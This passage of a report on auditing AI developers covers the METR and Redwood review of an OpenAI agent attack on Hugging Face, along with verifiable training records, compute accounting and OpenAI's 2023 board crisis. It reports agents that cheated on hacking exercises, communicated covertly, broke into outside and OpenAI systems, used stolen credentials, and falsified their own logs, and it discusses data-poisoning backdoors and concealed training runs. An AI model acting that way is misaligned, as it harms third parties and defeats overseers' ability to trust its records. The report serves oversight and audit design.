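Most of these demands produce documents. A document shows only that someone wrote it, so its value as evidence depends on what the writer knew and who they expected to read it.

Suppose the engineer's company hands over a request ticket from March, in which an employee asks for 1,000 chips and names the chief executive as the person who approved the job. The employee wrote it to get the chips, before anyone had complained, and so had little reason to lie. The company also hands over a memo that it wrote in June, after the engineer complained, calling the job a routine experiment. Such a memo is perhaps 90% likely if the job was routine and perhaps 70% likely if it was not, since the company would still want one. The memo's likelihood ratio for the allegation is then about 0.78, which would lower a 67% probability that the allegation is true to only 61%.

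Staff who expect an investigation may avoid creating evidence. They can phone instead of writing, use disappearing messages, or copy a lawyer, hoping the company can withhold the conversation as legal advice. So the absence of an incriminating email from a careful executive is weak evidence that nothing improper happened. If ordinary approvals at the company always leave a ticket and this job has none, that is more suspicious.

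A company can also give an honest answer that is wrong. Virkkunen said that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. When officials ask how many incidents occurred, they learn how many the company noticed and chose to classify as incidents. They should therefore ask how it defined an incident, which automatic alerts it dismissed, and how many test sessions it searched. METR found that some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified records of their own commands, so even a log that no employee has edited may be unreliable.

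An insider can make a demand much more precise. An official who doesn't know how the company works may ask for "all documents about training bias" and receive more pages than anyone can review, or a long argument about what the phrase means. If the insider supplies the project's code name and the name of the database that holds job requests, the official can ask for a few specific records. A narrow demand is also easier to defend in court. But it may reveal who talked, so the official should request those records along with others of the same kind.

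### Copies that the company does not control

Officials can check a company's answers by demanding the same facts from other organisations. Curi reports that the FTC will later send demands to third-party AI organisations. The story doesn't name them, but METR, whose researchers examined OpenAI's records of the attack, would be an obvious choice. So would Irregular, the testing firm linked to several of the summer's incidents.

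The FTC has compelled cloud companies to answer questions about AI before. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about their investments and partnerships within 45 days. It used a separate power that lets it study an industry without investigating a particular violation. The orders covered agreements, governance rights and the topics of regular meetings, so the agency could compare the investor's and the developer's accounts of the same deal.

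In the engineer's case, an official could demand job records from the company and usage records from the hosting firm on the same day. Suppose the host recorded 5.4 million chip-hours on the company's account during the nine days, but the company's listed jobs total only 5.184 million. The missing 216,000 chip-hours would match the run the engineer describes. The official should calculate the gap for other weeks too, because careless record-keeping might leave 4% unexplained all year.

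Contractors and auditors are less independent than they look, because a testing firm depends on developers for work and an auditor has usually seen only what the developer chose to show. Representative Greg Casar made a similar complaint about the review of the Hugging Face attack, calling METR and Redwood's researchers "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access. The researchers' notes could still help, because they record what OpenAI had shown outsiders by a certain date. If OpenAI later told the FTC that it had no such records, the notes would contradict it. A confidentiality agreement with the developer would not normally excuse a contractor or auditor from complying with a compulsory demand.

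If everything outside auditors write down can end up with a prosecutor, developers may refuse to admit them, and the auditors may keep fewer notes. An agency can reduce both risks by going first to the cloud provider, which has to keep usage records for billing, and asking auditors only for what it cannot get elsewhere.

Officials can also compare the answers a company gives to different governments. Hawley asked OpenAI for every incident since its founding, and the AI Office asked how many there had been and which were in Europe. The answers need not match exactly, because the questions differ, but OpenAI would need to explain why a European incident was missing from Hawley's list. The FTC must keep most of what it receives confidential, although it can share documents with other law enforcement agencies under certain conditions and must give them to congressional committees that demand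 them. A journalist may never see any of it unless an agency files a lawsuit.

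## METR and Redwood at OpenAI: six days with the records

Three outside researchers had read many of OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack weeks before Senator Hawley wrote to the company. They had no legal power to demand anything. OpenAI invited them and decided much of what they could see and publish.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was running. In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly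 assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. About 700 agents then joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal-only model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### The terms

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra under contract. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six.

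The agreement limited METR and Redwood to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was sensible because perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The question was also convenient for OpenAI, since other people had designed the exercises.

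OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Those dates excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI had investigated itself.

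OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge, and they stated that it had not. This safeguard is useful because it lets readers know whether there is a serious gap even when they can't learn what is in it. But the acknowledged gaps include some of the context on how OpenAI trained and used HPIM, which anyone investigating the secret use of an internal-only model would want. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private version had more than 100.

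The investigators took no payment, but they used free computing that would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's usual prices. They could not query HPIM. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

### What the extra visits changed

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day they also got the full set of 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or what was missing.

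On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data that would resolve this. They offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts the investigators had been studying covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

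OpenAI invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI chose the transcripts with a simple search for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board, similar to one the investigators had proposed. That left OpenAI's staff much less room to decide what was relevant.

With nearly all the transcripts, the investigators could see who had written and read each message, and follow a project from one agent to the next. They found that a name they had taken for a stage of a project belonged to an agent that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the work had ended after two days, as planned, the report would have contained neither finding.

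People outside OpenAI had also misjudged the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigators reported, described the goal as stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that the agents were mostly seeking information about the scorer. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own logs, because the break-in would have looked much the same with either goal.

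### How complete were the records?

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They repeated their test with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to a likely author, but could not trace the last one.

From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That claim is slightly stronger than a sample of 100 messages can support, because if one of the 100 has no known author, the true share of such messages could be as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence. The transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of the activity, because some ended early and others had lost sections when an agent's working environment reset.

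The test starts from messages on one board, so it would also miss an agent that joined the attack without posting there. Wijk and colleagues found some communication elsewhere, though they think it was a small minority.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. If someone had removed an agent's transcript and all its messages, the test would not have detected it. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did this. The agents might also have been able to delete messages, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, they had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but never saw one succeed.

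A record from outside OpenAI would allow a better test. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator could pick 100 at random and look for each in OpenAI's transcripts. Any action without a match would be evidence of an agent missing from the transcripts, even if OpenAI no longer had any trace of it. Wijk and colleagues made one small comparison of this kind and found the transcripts consistent with Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

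### Records that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, the agents deliberately falsified entries about what they had done. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people. But an investigator who reads a falsified transcript gets the same false information as the scorer.

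The true number of cases is probably higher, because the search missed some that the investigators found by other means. The search was also much more likely to find clumsy falsification than skilful falsification. Wijk and colleagues doubt there was much skilful falsification, because they would have expected to see attempts of middling quality too, and found none.

This argument is reasonable for hundreds of agents that shared their methods on a message board, but it would be much weaker for a single employee with permission to edit the logs, who could falsify one entry without practising first.

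An investigator should therefore look for a second record of any action that matters, in a place the suspect had no access to. If a transcript shows that an agent sent a file to another company, that company's server should have a record of receiving it. A tamper-proof log would not be enough, because it would preserve an entry that was false from the start.

### Reading with a model that took part

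Most of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Even if each had only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Copies of Sol were therefore judging an attack that other copies of Sol had taken part in. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

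The investigators noticed plenty of mistakes in Sol's work. Sol overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved the behaviour.

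The results also depended on how the investigators worded their instructions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them, including the last search for agents evading security checks.

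Sol's errors matter most for claims that something was rare or absent. When Sol flags a suspicious passage, a person can read it and judge whether Sol was right. But Sol found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and nobody can confirm that figure without knowing how many cases Sol missed.

People can estimate this by reading a random sample of the passages that Sol marked as harmless. If they read 300 and find nothing, the rule of thumb used earlier puts the share of missed passages at no more than 1%. In a million passages, that could still be 10,000 missed passages. Investigators can also plant dummy passages, as they can when searching chat logs.

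A model from another developer would be better for reading the transcripts, since it would have less in common with the models under investigation. OpenAI might refuse to send the confidential transcripts to a rival, but it could run a model with public weights on its own machines.

Checking Sol with a lie detector would be less reliable. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors that had full access to a model's internal activity. The detectors scored 0.99 on average on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. A score of 1 means the detector always ranks lies above honest replies, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

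### Did OpenAI have too much control?

Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of how little authority outside auditors can have, and Representative Casar made a similar complaint about "hand-picked investigators". The investigators were unpaid, but that only partly addresses these criticisms. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe that future access depends on favourable findings.

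Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on good relations with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on drafts. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the report's facts than its warm praise of OpenAI's cooperation.

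They defend voluntary access on the grounds that it produced evidence nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have had so soon. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the investigators' text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also chose to confirm that its earlier data had been badly incomplete. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that it did not use its right to redact just to avoid embarrassment.

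The terms were not unusual for METR. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR let participating companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. A company without editorial control can still influence what readers conclude by withholding facts.

METR thinks a full investigation needs much more. According to The Decoder, METR published a proposal the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, saying that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to learn which parts caused the problem. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

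At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not HPIM or the training data. So they could describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but they could not test whether HPIM would have done something worse in other circumstances or find out how it came to behave this way.

METR's proposal also allows for narrower early investigations that quickly give the public the basic facts. This investigation did so about six weeks after the attack. That is a good reason to accept restrictive terms once, as long as nobody treats the result as the full investigation.

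### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Ability to detect concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Almost none, because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Can find careless practice and selective reporting, but not a long-running effort to deceive |
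| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Can find most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Can find deliberate deception by a company that is trying to defeat the audit |

At AAL-4, several teams with no ties to one another would make unannounced inspections, test the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report undeclared computing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this level infeasible.

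The OpenAI investigation does not fit neatly into any assurance level, because it examined one incident and not the company's general safety practices. Its free computing alone was worth as much as a whole AAL-1 audit, and the investigators read far more raw evidence than such an audit usually includes. But it gave little more assurance than AAL-1 that OpenAI had hidden nothing from them, because OpenAI collected all the data and the investigators mostly had to take its word that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts.

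More data can sometimes make up for less access to a model. Lie detectors tested by Goyal and colleagues scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal activity, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer of internal activity. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, they scored 0.98. For a different task, measuring whether a simple classifier treated two groups unequally, extra queries helped much more than internal access.

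OpenAI offered a similar exchange, withholding HPIM but supplying more transcripts and computing. This worked well for reconstructing a week of events, but it could not show what HPIM would do in a new situation, because transcripts record only its past behavior. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues did not involve investigating an incident, so they don't show how many transcripts would make up for lack of access to a model like HPIM.

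### If management were accused

OpenAI had already admitted the attack when the investigators arrived, and the suspects were AI agents. The company's managers may have wanted to limit the embarrassment, but they also had good reason to find out what had happened. In the engineer's case, the chief executive would be choosing which records about himself outsiders could see.

The investigators would therefore need to answer to someone other than the company. Independent directors or a regulator should choose them, guarantee their fee whatever they find, and receive the full report before anyone redacts it. An outsider should decide whether the company can keep something out of the public version. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people wait before moving between auditing a company and working for it.

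The investigators should also choose which dates to examine. The run the engineer describes lasted nine days. Somebody would have planned it earlier and perhaps tidied the records later, so an inquiry limited to those nine days could miss both.

Interviews would be harder too. OpenAI's researchers could discuss the agents' behaviour at work while accusing their employer of little beyond what it had already admitted. The engineer's colleagues would be giving evidence about the person who runs the company, so they should be able to speak away from the office and without a company lawyer present. The investigators should choose whom to invite.

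Brundage and colleagues say that if the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they count the refusal against it. OpenAI had a plausible security reason for locking HPIM away. The chief executive might give the same reason for locking away the model that favours him, and the directors could then ask an outside security expert to check that reason.

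The test of completeness would work in the engineer's case if the investigators started from the hosting firm's records. In the earlier example, the secret run used 4% of the chip-hours the host recorded. The investigators could pick 100 of those chip-hours at random and ask the company to produce the job that accounts for each one. The chance that at least one belongs to the secret run is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. If they picked the 100 from the company's list of jobs, the chance would be zero, because whoever hid the run would have left it off the list.

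## OPEN-1B: training that outsiders can check

METR and Redwood had to rely on OpenAI to collect the records they read. A developer could make outsiders less dependent on its word by recording a training run in a form they can check by repeating the calculations. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a small language model to show that this is possible. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *OPEN-1B*. It has 1.6 billion weights, and they trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 Nvidia chips for about a month. They published the training data, the code, a copy of the model from every 100th step of training, and a program that can replay any step, even on a home computer.

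### What the record contains

The run took 80,957 steps. In most of them, the chips processed about 4.7 million tokens and then adjusted the weights slightly. At each step, software hashed the data, the weights, the calculated changes and the optimizer's state (running averages of past changes, which affect the next one), and the run ended in a single hash.

This commits Gensyn to its account, because nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. If the company later swapped a batch of data or altered one weight in the record, the hashes would no longer match.

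A secretive developer could also commit to a file without revealing it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives a standard method of adding a random string to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can identify the file by hashing guesses. The developer could give a regulator the hash today and show an investigator the file only if a dispute arose.

### Replaying one step

An auditor checks a step of OPEN-1B as follows:

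1. Load the weights and the optimizer's state from just before the step.
2. Rebuild the same batch of text from the dataset and the run's random seed, a starting number that determines every random choice.
3. Do the work of all 48 chips one after another, adding up their results in the order the original machines used.
4. Update the weights, hash the result and compare it with the published hash.

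If Gensyn had secretly used other data in that step, the hashes would differ.

Ordinary training would fail this test even if the developer were honest, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently, so their answers differ in the last digits. These differences grow over many training steps.

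Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes every chip add numbers in the same order and round them the same way, which sometimes means making a more capable chip behave like a less capable one. The training text also stays in the same order however many machines take part. Gensyn had to restart the run several times because of engineering problems, and it used the hashes to check the repeated steps.

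The audit depends on RepOps, though, which is proprietary. A mistake or a trick hidden in the library could affect the original run and every replay in the same way, so ideally a second team would write its own version. Gensyn also has a commercial reason to promote this kind of checking. Its paper *Verde* presents RepOps as a way to verify work in a market for computing from untrusted suppliers, and Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a crypto token tied to the company's network. This commercial interest matters less than usual because sceptics can run the test themselves.

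### What exact repetition costs

Donaghy and colleagues say that exact repeatability made training about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software. That figure excludes hashing; with a hash at every step, as in the real run, training was 6.7 times slower. The comparison also understates the slowdown because Gensyn's software used fast 8-bit arithmetic while the ordinary software used 16-bit. With both at 16 bits and no hashing, Gensyn's software was almost nine times slower.

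Even a fivefold slowdown would be hard for a frontier developer to accept. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips would take 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With the slowdown, they would take about five months. That run would also be some 20,000 times larger than anything Gensyn has demonstrated here, since OPEN-1B used very roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### How many steps should an auditor check?

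Judging by the speed of the original run, replaying one step on one of Gensyn's chips would take about 15 minutes, and replaying every step would take more than two years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to certify different steps. They do not report how many steps outsiders have checked.

An auditor can also replay a random sample of steps and use the earlier formula for rare triggers to calculate her chance of finding at least one false step. If 1% of the steps are false and she replays 300, that chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

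This figure assumes that the developer committed to the complete record before she chose the steps, that it could not predict her choice, and that a false step always fails the replay. *SciCheck* (2026), a similar scheme for scientific research, deals with the first two assumptions by having the scientist put a hash on a public ledger and then using a random number generated afterwards to select the parts the verifier checks.

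In OPEN-1B, the saved copies of the model are 100 steps apart. To check a step between two copies, an auditor presumably has to start from the earlier one and replay about 50 steps on average. Testing 300 random steps would then require replaying about 15,000 steps, nearly a fifth of the run, though she could also check the extra steps. Testing only the steps right after a saved copy would be quicker, but someone cheating would know which steps to run honestly.

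A saboteur may also need to falsify far fewer than 1% of the steps, which is about 810 in this run. The 250 malicious documents in the backdoor experiment mentioned earlier would easily fit into one step. A sample of 300 steps would have a 0.4% chance of including that step. If the saboteur spread the documents over 250 steps, the same sample would include at least one of those steps about 60% of the time. It is unclear whether the documents would still work if they were all in one step, but only replaying every step could rule out the change.

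Even a perfect replay does not show that the declared data is harmless. If someone had slipped the 250 documents into the published dataset before training, every step would still pass, and a reader would have to find them among more than 300 million others.

### Earlier proofs and how people can fake them

Older methods avoid most of the slowdown by accepting an approximate match. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model that someone else later claimed. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier reruns the training between some of these saved points and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a history would take at least as much work as training the model.

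This was too optimistic, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites later research in which attackers produced false proofs with little computation. A forger may choose initial weights that make the final weights easy to reach, invent data that steers the model towards them, or make up some of the saved versions and hope the verifier reruns others. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* traces some forgeries to the verifier's tolerance for rounding differences and tries to remove those differences, as Gensyn later did.

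*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers a more determined cheat, a company or government that knows the true training history and will spend more than the original training cost to hide it. Shavit proposes, among other measures, making the developer generate the starting weights from a short seed and commit to its data and settings before training. At that point the developer doesn't know what final weights the run will produce, so it can't construct a false history that leads to them. Shavit concedes that this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and much of the data doesn't exist beforehand.

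Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test based on memorization. They found that a language model fits a batch of text unusually well just after training on it and then partly forgets it. So if a developer trained on a batch between two saved versions of a model, as claimed, the later version should improve more on that batch than on text it has never seen. The verifier can test a small sample from every batch. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning and could add as little as 1.3% to the computing.

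However, the verifier needs to see the data and the weights, and Choi and colleagues tested models far smaller than today's frontier models. They also say that an efficient test will almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points. The test would therefore be more likely to catch a company that lied about a large part of its data than one that hid 250 documents.

The memory effect might still help in the engineer's case, even though nobody prepared for her allegation. If she names a data file and the company has kept versions of the model from before and after the alleged run, an investigator could test both on it. If the later version predicts the file much better than the earlier one but has not improved on similar text from elsewhere, that would be good evidence that somebody trained the model on the file.

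### Proving that no other run took place

An auditor who replays every step of OPEN-1B can confirm that Gensyn trained this model as declared, but not that Gensyn trained nothing else. Likewise, the engineer's company could present a perfect record of its authorised training and still have carried out the secret run. To rule that out, someone has to account for all the computing time on the company's chips.

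Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The developer accounts for enough of its chips' time that the rest could not have produced a forbidden run. Suppose the engineer's company uses 25,000 chips, which provide 5.4 million chip-hours in nine days, and an auditor can confirm how much time the declared jobs needed to within 10%. Up to 540,000 chip-hours could then be unexplained, which is more than enough to hide the run she describes, which took 216,000. But 10% of the company's chips would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute accounting therefore needs much less precision to rule out a hidden frontier run than to rule out a small one.

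The uncertainty is hard to remove because there are efficient and wasteful ways to do the same job. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A developer could declare the wasteful version, run the efficient one and use the spare time for something else. The hashing in OPEN-1B's method could hide other work in the same way. It took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of that delay. A developer that had secretly done so already could declare the slow version and use about a fifth of its chip time for other work.

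Baker and colleagues suggest giving each piece of work a certificate tied to the chip time it used. The developer could then account for all its chips only by disclosing all its certificates. The auditor would have to know how many chips there were. The developer would also have to claim that they were busy almost constantly, because otherwise it could explain any gap by saying that some were idle. A rough version of compute accounting, based on job logs and the host's bills, is possible today, but it is not yet possible to provide a reliable proof for every job.

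Limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips avoids the problem of wasteful jobs. If the links are too slow for the groups to train one model together, a large run is infeasible whatever the developer says the chips were doing. Existing network equipment can limit speeds, but an outsider would have to check that nobody changed the settings or added cables. The developer also couldn't use those chips for its own large runs. A secret run on 1,000 chips might still fit inside one group.

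Tamper-resistant records on the chips could catch smaller runs. In Shavit's design, a chip's built-in software makes a copy, at random moments, of the part of a model held in the chip's memory and stores a hash of that copy. Inspectors later choose chips at random, look for physical tampering, and ask the developer for the training history behind each hash. A secret run would leave hashes that the developer could not honestly explain.

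In one of Shavit's examples, each chip saves a hash every ten days on average. At that rate, a chip that worked on the engineer's run for nine days would have a 59% chance of holding at least one hash from it. Inspecting 96 of the company's 25,000 chips would give a 90% chance of finding such a hash. Without a tip, catching a run of about this size would take many more inspections. Shavit calculates that at a company with 100,000 chips, it would take about 24,300 a year if the run used some 120 chips for a month, but only 60 for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

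The inspectors would also need a register of who owns every chip, so that a company could not keep some out of the sample. Shavit thinks this is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more detailed record. Secure processors would issue receipts that count the operations used to produce each intermediate result and could include hashes of the data.

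Neither hardware system is ready for use. Shavit's design is high-level and has unsolved problems. Shavit also said in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design needs. Those chips will stay outside any such system until their owners replace them, unless chipmakers can add the features to chips already in use.

### Searching data that outsiders cannot read

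Outsiders may be able to query a company's training data even when the company keeps it secret. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined, which makes software for studying private data, tried this on a set of over 200,000 documents. Some came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had supplied a non-public collection about biological agents. The evaluator received mock documents with the same structure as the real ones and used them to write and test a search. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents, inspected the roughly 60 matches, and gave the evaluator only a summary.

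The search for *subtilis*, a soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents. The search for influenza found 57%, and only about a fifth of the documents it flagged were relevant. In the engineer's case, a search for the chief executive's name could also miss text that uses a nickname or mentions only his companies.

EleutherAI cooperated, but a dishonest developer could have run the search on a cleaned copy of the data. The evaluator could not prove which dataset the code had searched, a problem that EleutherAI leaves for future work. The developer also sees the question in advance, which could reveal the allegation.

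*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) addresses the problem of the cleaned copy. The developer commits to its data and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a statement without seeing the information behind it. The proof shows that this data produced the model, and a further proof shows that each audit answer came from the same data. Such proofs are still far too slow for frontier training. More simply, an outsider could receive a hash of the dataset before training and later watch someone compare it with the hash of the files being searched. This would expose a cleaned copy, but it would not prove that the model learned only from those files.

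### Recording how staff use an internal-only model

The same ideas could help outsiders check how a company uses an unreleased model. Software would record the text of every request and the model's answer, along with the account, time and model version. Every hour, it would combine the entries into one hash and send the hash to an outside organisation, while the company kept the entries.

An investigator could later ask for every request an account made in a given week, or search all the entries as EleutherAI's evaluator searched the documents. The hashes would show whether anyone had removed or rewritten an entry, but not whether an entry was false when first written, like the records that agents falsified at OpenAI.

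To test that, the investigator could rerun a random sample of requests on the recorded version of the model, although rounding would cause the same trouble as in training. *IMMACULATE* compares two ways of proving that a computation was correct without repeating it. Secure hardware runs at nearly full speed but has to be trusted, while zero-knowledge proofs give stronger guarantees but are much slower.

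None of this would record an employee who copied the weights to another machine and ran the model there. Only an accounting of the company's chips could reveal that, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The company would also need to restrict who can copy the weights.

### What a frontier developer could do now

A frontier developer could adopt the less demanding measures without noticeably slowing its training. It already saves versions of the model during large runs. It could also keep the random seeds and the order of the data, and give an outsider hashes of all this before and during each run. It could do the same for its job logs and for requests to internal-only models, and let outsiders search its datasets under supervision. Choi and colleagues' tests appear to require modest resources, but someone would have to try them on a frontier model before relying on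 them.

Exact replay takes too much compute for a whole frontier run, but it is more realistic for some of the smaller, later rounds of training, where the engineer's chief executive would most likely have interfered. A company could require exact replay for any round that changes a model the public uses, and release the model only if its weights match the hash at the end of the record. A secretly altered version would then fail the check even if nobody knew about the run that produced it.

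Few of these methods work if the company adopts them only after an accusation, because nobody can record a training run that has already finished. A board that wants this evidence has to order the recording before it suspects anyone, and should send the hashes to somebody the chief executive cannot overrule.

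## OpenAI's board in November 2023: acting on unverified evidence

A board without such records has to judge an accusation by what its staff bring it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its directors. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest, and the interim chief executive moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. Most of the staff threatened to leave. On 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back, and most of them gave up their seats.

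These directors were in much the same position as the director in the invented case, because senior staff were accusing Altman, the chief executive of the company that held the evidence. Unlike in the invented case, nobody had accused him of secretly training a model.

Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman by xAI's Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled anyone.

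### The memo and its main source

The directors' main document was a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, who described it under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had already heard his concerns and asked him for supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

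Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He wrote the memo to support a conclusion he had already reached, though its claims could still be true.

He had also checked very little of it. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap. If each retelling has an 80% chance of being accurate, a story that passes from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever to the directors has about a 51% chance of staying accurate. Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He had heard this from Murati too, and it did not occur to him to ask Brockman.

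The memo did suggest people the directors might talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had called them. He told the lawyers that he had since learned to treat second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

OpenAI's lawyer drew out most of these admissions, and OpenAI stood to benefit if the memo looked weak. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But the admissions embarrassed him, and he made them under oath.

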